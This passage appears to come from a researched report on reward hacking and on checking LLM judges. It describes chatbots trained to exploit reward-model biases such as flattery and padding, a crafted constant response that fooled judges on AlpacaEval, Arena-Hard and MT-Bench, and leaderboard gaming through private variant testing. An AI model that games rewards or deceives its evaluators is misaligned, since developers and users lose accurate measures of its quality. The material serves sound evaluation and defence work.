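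The policy began exploiting some features much sooner than others. When training it to follow instructions, the researchers found that it began exploiting favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, favoured words appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary improvement also made them more common, whereas self-praise appeared less often in successful answers. This explanation is tentative because there were only six successful cases. Whatever the cause, a short trial run could miss a bias that the policy starts to exploit later.

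### What the remedies delay or prevent

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy's score at that distance, which made the proxy more misleading. It can still prevent a collapse, as it did in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments. But it doesn't make the proxy more accurate, so it delays overoptimisation without raising the peak gold reward.

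Knowing when to stop training requires a second measurement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as the warning sign. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't affect this signal because it shifts all that judge's scores by the same amount. This holds for a judge that is always too generous, but the effect of a preference for length grows as the answers get longer. If both judges have that preference, a gap won't appear.

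Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that developers could use to decide when to stop training, without a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The measure can't be used to check whether the rubric describes a good answer.

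Larger reward models and stronger judges reduced the problem as well as delaying it. They raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments, kept answer length stable in Nemotron-Cascade, and prevented most of the wrongly awarded points at Scale AI. However, they cost more to run and can't correct a rubric that omits something important.

An ensemble combines several reward models trained separately. Suppose three models score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a second response 4.2, 1.0 and 1.1. The second response has the higher average, but its lowest score is much lower. A cautious developer who ranks responses by their lowest score would choose the first, because one model's mistakenly high score then can't outweigh the low scores from the others.

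An ensemble of reward models, like a panel of judges, doesn't help when all its models make the same error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state in the title of their 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also multiply the compute needed to train and run the reward model.

Bayesian reward models aim to represent uncertainty within a single model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a set of non-negative factors, most of them close to zero. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with the same weights for every response. Both the factors and the weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Training favours using few factors, which is meant to discourage the model from relying on incidental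 features.

Duan and colleagues report that keeping only a few useful factors in the reward model substantially reduces overoptimisation and works better on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives. But length predicts human choices in many datasets, so the model might well keep length as one of those factors. The method can remove accidental patterns more easily than a bias that the annotators share.

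New human labels help when the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit but did not test it. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, optimising to a distance of d = 4 with one reward model gives a gold reward of 4 × (1 − 0.3 × ln 4), or about 2.3. If the developer collects new labels and trains a new reward model after each unit of distance, each of the four stages adds 1, for a total of 4.

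This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can be added together. The estimate can't hold for very short stages, because the formula would then predict unlimited gains. New labels also leave the ordinary noise in each reward model unchanged.

Some developers similarly update their rubrics during training, for example by comparing the policy's latest responses with reference answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these updates respond only to tricks the policy has already used. It proposes simulating such tricks before training and revising the rubric to catch them.

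New labels and new criteria do not help if they measure the wrong thing. The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update were recent human feedback on ChatGPT's own answers, but OpenAI still found that they could favour agreeable responses.

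## Deliberate gaming of benchmarks and leaderboards

OpenAI unintentionally trained GPT-4o to flatter people because the reward had a weakness, and then withdrew that version. A developer can also exploit a weakness in a public benchmark on purpose, sometimes without any training, for example by instructing a chatbot to pad its answers only during the test. Developers usually want to know if their chatbot has learned to exploit a reward model, because the product suffers. But a developer who games a benchmark gains as long as nobody finds out, so the people who run the benchmark or outsiders have to do the checking.

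Developers have an incentive to game benchmarks because a high win rate is good advertising. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a new model can need weeks or months to collect enough human votes. An automatic benchmark can give the model's developer a score to quote much sooner. Near the top of a leaderboard, a few points can also decide which company announces first place.

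### A constant response that outscored real chatbots

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how well a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the user asks, could score on benchmarks. They first tried texts containing only praise for their own accuracy and completeness, which got a win rate of less than 1% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They then wrote a text designed to disrupt the judge's reading of the comparison, and refined it automatically without using the benchmarks' questions.

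| Benchmark | Hand-written text | Refined text | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first-turn score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The refined text used to cheat AlpacaEval had a raw win rate of 76.9%, and the benchmark's correction for length added almost 10 points because the text was short. The correction offsets the estimated disadvantage of a short answer, even if the answer is short because it contains nothing useful.

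A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that a model answered the questions. But the study was a proof of concept and gives no evidence that any developer reached a published ranking this way.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues also tried the hand-written text on two other judges. The table compares the results with how often each judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on ordinary AlpacaEval answers. The GPT-4 agreement figure comes from AlpacaEval's records.

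| Judge | Agreement with people | Win rate of the hand-written text | After refinement against that judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 68.8% | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 2.9% | 95.4% |

GPT-4 and the larger Llama model agreed with people equally often, but only GPT-4 was fooled by the hand-written text. A judge's agreement with people on honest answers is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle answers written to deceive it. The researchers suggest that the Llama models resisted because they were worse at following instructions, which would mean that more capable judges could be easier to fool in this way.

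All three judges date from 2023 or 2024. Arena-Hard has since changed its prompts and its judges, so the score of 83.0 doesn't carry over to the current version. A newer judge that resists the original text may still be fooled by a refined one, since both Llama models resisted the original until the researchers refined it against them.

### The best of several noisy scores

A person would quickly notice that a chatbot giving the same response to every prompt isn't answering the questions, but entrants can game human votes in other ways. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found, in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that about a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences. Private testing is a subtler problem because it requires no dishonest votes.

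Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the scores privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traced 27 such models to Meta and 10 to Google between January and March 2025, and none to academic laboratories. A developer can enter many variants, release the one with the highest score and say nothing about the others.

Suppose a developer enters five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300. Each copy receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, which gives its score a standard error of about 11 points. The scores might be 1291, 1304, 1297, 1313 and 1295, which average 1300. The developer publishes only the highest, which overstates the model's true score by 13 points.

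The expected gain from luck depends on the number of variants and votes. These figures assume that all the variants are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

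*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the real site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so it has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the argument about luck.

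### Arena's reply

Arena's first response, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

LMArena's fuller reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, makes better points. It puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had used a simulation to claim a much larger gain, but its figures conflict. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20, although more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose for the simulation.

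LMArena also replies that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable with so few votes. But a developer can gain from ordinary noise alone by publishing the higher score.

Votes collected after a model's release reduce the error in its score. If the score is 22 points too high after 1,000 test votes, adding 2,000 post-release votes cuts the expected excess to about 7 points, and counting only the post-release votes removes it.

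Testing many variants is harder to judge when the variants really do differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, argues that helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the winner's score will be about 46 points above the average variant's true score. About 35 of those points are real, and the other 11 are luck that fresh votes will remove.

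Those 35 points reflect a real preference among Arena's voters for the winning variant, but the developer can't tell from the test whether they prefer it for better answers or for a style that suits them. A rival with equally good variants that enters only one will, on average, score 35 points lower, even with fresh votes. The strongest part of the criticism is therefore unequal access to testing rather than statistical luck.

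LMArena says that every developer may enter as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised that a later version of the policy would state that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier version had not made this clear. If only some developers knew they could do this, they had an advantage over the rest.

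### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a version different from the downloadable one ranked second on Arena. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", which Willison at first missed. The name on the leaderboard also contained the word "Experimental", but according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, there was no indication there that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

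LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

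Style control, which corrects for length and some formatting, moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so those features explain little of the difference between the two versions. It does not correct for tone or emoticons, and the experimental version may also have given answers that people had good reason to prefer. The drop to 32nd place may also exaggerate the difference in scores, since The Decoder notes that many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores.

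Tuning a chatbot to please people is ordinary product development. The ranking misled readers because Meta had not released the experimental version that earned it. If it had, the score would have accurately reflected what Arena's voters thought of that product.

Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is a separate accusation from training on test questions, and it is consistent with what happened on Arena.

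### How well the defences work

Hiding the test questions stops entrants from memorising or training on them, but it did little against the constant response. When Zheng, Pang and colleagues refined that response on AlpacaEval's actual questions, its length-controlled win rate with the two Llama judges rose from about 95% to over 99%, so hiding the questions would have lowered its win rate by only about four points. Hiding the judge's exact instructions didn't help much either. A response refined on paraphrased instructions still had a 92.1% win rate when the smaller Llama judge used the official ones.

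Many of the prompts that visitors write on Arena repeat earlier ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Developers with many models on the site see more of these prompts. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

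To test the effect of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. Their win rates against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not extend to that test. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge, and the experiment doesn't show that Arena's voters would have noticed an equal improvement. Training on real users' requests may also make a chatbot more useful to them, which isn't gaming.

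**Reading the answers** is a simple defence that would immediately expose a constant response. If only 10% of answers contain a trick, someone who reads 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If 1% do, the chance falls to 26%, but a trick that rare can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point. This defence works only if the reader recognises the trick and the benchmark requires entrants to submit their answers for checking. Automatic screening is less reliable. The hand-written text passed a filter for improbable strings of words because the filter had to be lenient enough to let ordinary answers through.

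Giving the same response to every question is also the easiest kind of cheating to notice. Zheng, Pang and colleagues added manipulative text to GPT-3.5's genuine answers and raised their win rate above 90% with Llama models as judges. Someone skimming for answers that ignore the question might miss the added text.

A panel of several judges would have caught the hand-written text. Its win rates with three judges were 76.8%, 2.9% and 0.4%, so a panel that used the median would have reported 2.9%, and the disagreement would also have been a warning. The refined texts succeeded against individual judges, but this doesn't show that one text could fool several unrelated judges at once. A panel wouldn't prevent a lucky score on Arena, where people vote and the error comes from having too few votes.

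Disclosure rules address the problems that inspection can't. By September 2025, if LMArena had tested a model before release, it marked the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrived. It had originally promised to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models at once, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The newer rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

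Arena's policy of April 2026 also addresses the Maverick problem. A developer that first releases a model on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the version it will release publicly. If the two differ, the model comes off the leaderboard until Arena can test it again. The rule relies on the developer's honesty at first, but outsiders can compare the two versions once the public one is available.

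Developers may still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw them. The policy does not require them to publish how many they tried. With that number and the vote counts, readers could estimate how much of an early score came from luck.

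## Checking a judge and correcting its errors with a small human sample

A judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench is a poor guide to how well it will agree with them on a developer's own task. To measure that agreement, the developer needs human labels for a few hundred of the responses the judge will score. The developer can also use these labels to estimate how far the judge's average score is from the average people would give.

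### What the human sample should contain

The developer should draw the sample at random from the responses the judge will score and have several people label each sampled response independently. The developer can then check whether the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

The sample also needs enough bad answers, because many judges are lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore's AICET centre, tested 14 models, which recognised over 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of the sample were valid, a judge with those rates would match the human labels about 89% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.25.

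Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 evenly split comparisons, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.14.

### Two checklists

Norman and colleagues turned their findings on 21 judges into a protocol with five steps:

- Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main figure, alongside raw agreement.
- Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure the lean towards one position.
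- Repeat every judgement at least three times, at temperature zero and without stored responses.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one that measures preference and one that measures correctness.
- If agreement between repeated runs exceeds 0.95, check that the lean is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol has no minimum kappa, so a judge that agrees with people only slightly better than chance could complete all five steps. It also relies on benchmarks, which can't replace labels from the intended task. Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures, so a developer who plans to run the judge at a higher temperature should repeat the judgements at that temperature.

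Google published similar guidance in October 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises developers to score the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also advises them to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

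According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that consensus between models can help spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Growing disagreement is a useful warning. Continued agreement is only weak evidence that the evaluations are still sound, because models can agree through a shared bias or a memorised shortcut, as Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

Some of this checking can be automated. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND that generates tests for a particular combination of model and rubric.

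### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a person, which neither checklist does. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others. Suppose three experts label 100 answers. When the test leaves out the first expert, the results are:

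| Who is closer to the other two experts | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge and the first expert are equally close | 70 |
| The judge | 12 |
| The first expert | 18 |

The judge does at least as well as the expert on 82% of the answers, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 88%. Because a judge is much cheaper, Calderon and colleagues lower the human's figure by 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The judge's 82% therefore has to be significantly higher than 68%, and it is (p = 0.006).

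The test repeats this for each annotator and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The result depends heavily on the allowance and the sample size. With a 10-point allowance, the judge in the example would have to beat 78%, and 100 answers would be too few to show that it did. With 50 answers and the same proportions, p would be about 0.04, and if all three comparisons gave that result, the judge would fail after the adjustment. The test doesn't prove that a judge that fails is bad or that one that passes is as good as an expert.

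Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. No model passed on MT-Bench, even with the 20-point allowance. Most MT-Bench items had labels from only two of the three experts, so each comparison usually depended on one other expert's verdict. On SummEval, no model passed with the basic prompt, but two passed once the prompt included four examples of human ratings. A pass therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt should run the test again.

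### What each method would accept

The two approaches gave different results for GPT-4o on MT-Bench. In Norman and colleagues' study, it had a lean of 0.045, well within their limit, so their protocol would not rule it out. In Calderon and colleagues' main test, it did not win against any of the three experts.

The protocol would reject Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B because their published leans are above 0.10, even though their verdicts were very stable. If the published figures are twice the actual lean, both judges would be within the limit. Either judge could pass the alternative annotator test, because it doesn't swap the answers or repeat the judgements. A judge that always favours the first of two close answers might still agree with people often enough to pass.

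A developer can first measure the judge's bias and repeatability, then run the alternative annotator test on the intended task, using verdicts from both orders of each pair of answers.

The alternative annotator test also requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. Public votes and crowdsourced ratings often don't meet these conditions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that works without annotators' identities. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the judge's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes.

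By default, the test allows the judge to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.50, alpha must stay reliably above 0.45 when the judge is added. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little agreement for the judge to preserve.

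### Correcting the pass rate

Even a judge that passes these tests can give a biased average. Suppose it marks answers as acceptable or not, and passes 80% of a chatbot's answers. The human sample shows that it recognises 95% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 60% of bad ones (its specificity). The judge therefore wrongly passes 40% of the bad answers. If θ is the true share of good answers,

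0.80 = 0.95 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%

Of 1,000 answers, about 727 would be good and 273 bad. The judge would pass 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, 800 in total.

Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They point out that the direction of the bias depends on the chatbot's true share of good answers. This judge overrates chatbots whose share is below 89% and underrates those above it. It also understates differences between chatbots, because a 10-point increase in the true share raises the pass rate by only 5.5 points.

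The formula can also give an impossible result, which is a sign that the error rates are wrong. A judge that passes 40% of bad answers and 95% of good ones can't have an overall pass rate below 40%. If it passes only 30% of a new chatbot's answers, the formula gives a negative share of good answers, so the old error rates probably don't apply.

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, so the corrected figure's margin of error should include their uncertainty. If they come from a small sample, that margin can be much wider than the one for the judge's raw pass rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate in a similar way and allows them to differ between types of output.

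### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average without separating the two kinds of error. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a small random sample:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

Suppose a chatbot has written 5,000 answers, and people label 200 of them, chosen at random.

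| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call the answer good | 142 | 8 | 150 |
| People call the answer bad | 20 | 30 | 50 |

People passed 75% of the sample and the judge passed 81%, so the correction is −6 points. If the judge passes 80% of the other 4,800 answers, the corrected estimate for them is 80 − 6 = 74%. This is 1 point lower than the human pass rate on the sample because the judge's results suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest.

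The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores) / N + (variance of the difference between judge and human) / n

N is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and n is the size of the human sample. A large N makes the first part very small. The second part is small only if the judge usually agrees with people, and scoring more answers with the judge doesn't reduce it.

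A refined version is a weighted average of this estimate and the one from human labels alone, with the weight that minimizes variance. With enough data to choose the weight well, it is at least as precise as the human-only estimate. The table applies each method to the same 200 labels, using simple formulas for the 95% margins.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Margin of error, in points |
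|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±1.1 |
| Human labels alone | 75% | ±6.0 |
| Error-rate correction | 73% | ±8.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 74% | ±4.8 |

The judge alone has by far the narrowest margin, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias. The error-rate correction does worse here than using the human sample alone, because it uses the sample only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out the 75% pass rate from human raters.

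The error-rate correction is more useful when the labels come from another set of answers. Suppose the developer has labels only for an older chatbot, half of whose answers were good, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots. The judge passed 40% of the older chatbot's bad answers and failed 5% of its good ones, so its average was 17.5 points too high (0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 5). Subtracting this from the new chatbot's 80% would give 62.5%, while the error-rate correction would give the correct 73%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason.

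### Why the saving in human labels is limited

With the best weight, the 200 labels in the example are worth about as much as 307 labels without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that any unbiased correction of this kind faces a limit, however many answers the judge scores. It can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

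1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The judge can predict only a share ρ² of the variation in human verdicts, and people still have to measure the rest. In the example, ρ² is 0.36, so even with unlimited judge verdicts, the human labels would be only as informative as 1.57 times as many labels without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues then considered the case where the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. They proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 in this case, so the factor can't exceed 2. A developer would still need at least half as many human labels as without a judge to get the same precision.

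This is because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is checking. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge's verdict is also correct 90 times. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Answers it rejects | ρ² | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten good answers | 20, including all ten bad ones | 0.44 | 1.8 |
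| It rejects five good answers and passes five bad ones | 10, including five bad ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| It passes ten bad answers | None | 0 | 1 |

If people accept 90% of a chatbot's answers and a judge agrees with them 90% of the time, the judge may still be of little use. At best, it catches every answer people reject, but half of its rejections are false alarms. At worst, it passes every answer, and its verdicts are useless. Raw agreement therefore doesn't show how many human labels a judge can save.

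The savings in practice were often smaller than the limit. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the largest possible factor stayed below 2, though it came close for some models. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below 2 for models as good as the judge. In 2018, a similar method using the automatic metrics of the time saved only about 10%.

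### When the limit doesn't apply

The limit of 2 no longer holds if judging is much easier than answering. For example, a judge with a reference answer may make far fewer mistakes than the chatbot it grades. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit rises from 2 to 8. The limit can also rise when a strong judge grades a weak chatbot, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. A developer can also sample some types of question more heavily than others, but this rarely helped much with leading models in Dorner and colleagues' experiments.

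The assumption usually fails when people compare two chatbots of similar quality, because each wins about half the time while the judge agrees with people on more than half of the comparisons. The general formula still applies, but the savings are small. If people and the judge each pick either chatbot half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on chatbots of similar quality, which gives a ρ² of 0.16. Combining 200 human labels with the judge's labels would then be worth at most 238 human labels alone. The judge would have to agree with people on more than 85% of these close comparisons to double the value of the human labels.

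### Passing uncertain cases on

A developer can also decide which individual verdicts to trust, instead of correcting an average. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a series of judge models and accepts a verdict only if the judge is confident enough, with a statistical guarantee of how often accepted verdicts agree with people. It estimates confidence with Simulated Annotators, a method that needs no outside supervision. Using the series of judges often gave more precise results than using the strongest judge for every verdict, and it cost less.

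That system passes cases between models, but a developer can use people as the last step. Suppose a judge is confident about 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and people label 100 of those 600 and agree with the judge on 93. The developer could accept all 600 verdicts and have people decide the other 400. At Commey's estimate of over $1 per human judgement, the 500 labels would cost at least $500, instead of $1,000 for labelling every comparison. With only 100 labels to check the judge, though, the developer could guarantee only about 87% agreement on the accepted verdicts, rather than the observed 93%. The developer also has to set the confidence threshold before using these labels to check it.

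Escalating a judge's uncertain verdicts to people works best if most of its mistakes are among them. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues mainly reversed low-confidence verdicts in typed decision models, which is encouraging. But high-confidence verdicts can also be wrong, so people should keep checking a random sample of them.

Dropping the cases a judge is unsure about, instead of sending them to people, can distort a comparison between chatbots. If the judge is often unsure about one chatbot's failures, leaving those answers out raises that chatbot's score. Dorner and colleagues warn of this bias in methods that let the judge abstain.

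### When the tested model changes

A correction measured on one chatbot may be wrong for the next, because the judge's errors depend on the answers it reads. Suppose a new version writes more convincing mistakes, and the judge now rejects only 40% of bad answers instead of 60%. If it still passes 80% of all answers, the old error rates give a true share of 73%, but the correct figure is

(0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 57%

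This can happen during training, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers against rubrics.

An old correction can also become wrong when the chatbot improves. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and 80 of its own are right. Chatbot A gets those 80 questions right plus five that the judge gets wrong, while chatbot B gets the same 80 right plus ten that the judge gets wrong.

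| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 90 |
| Answers that match the judge's | 95 | 90 |
| Judge's score after subtracting A's bias of 10 | 85 | 80 |

A scores higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes. A developer who measured the judge's bias on A and reused it for B would conclude that B, the better chatbot, was 5 points worse. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's ranking is completely reversed whenever every tested model gets right everything the judge gets right, and more. They conclude that developers need to measure the bias separately for each model.

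The correction can also go out of date even when the chatbot stays the same. Users may start to ask different questions, and a company may update a judge without announcing it or changing its name. Kleinkop and colleagues tested a system that tracks the judge's error on the most recent human ratings and revises the judge's prompt when the error passes a threshold. Their simulation had human ratings for every conversation turn, but a developer with only occasional ratings would notice a change later. Each new version of the chatbot or the judge therefore needs its own random sample of human labels.
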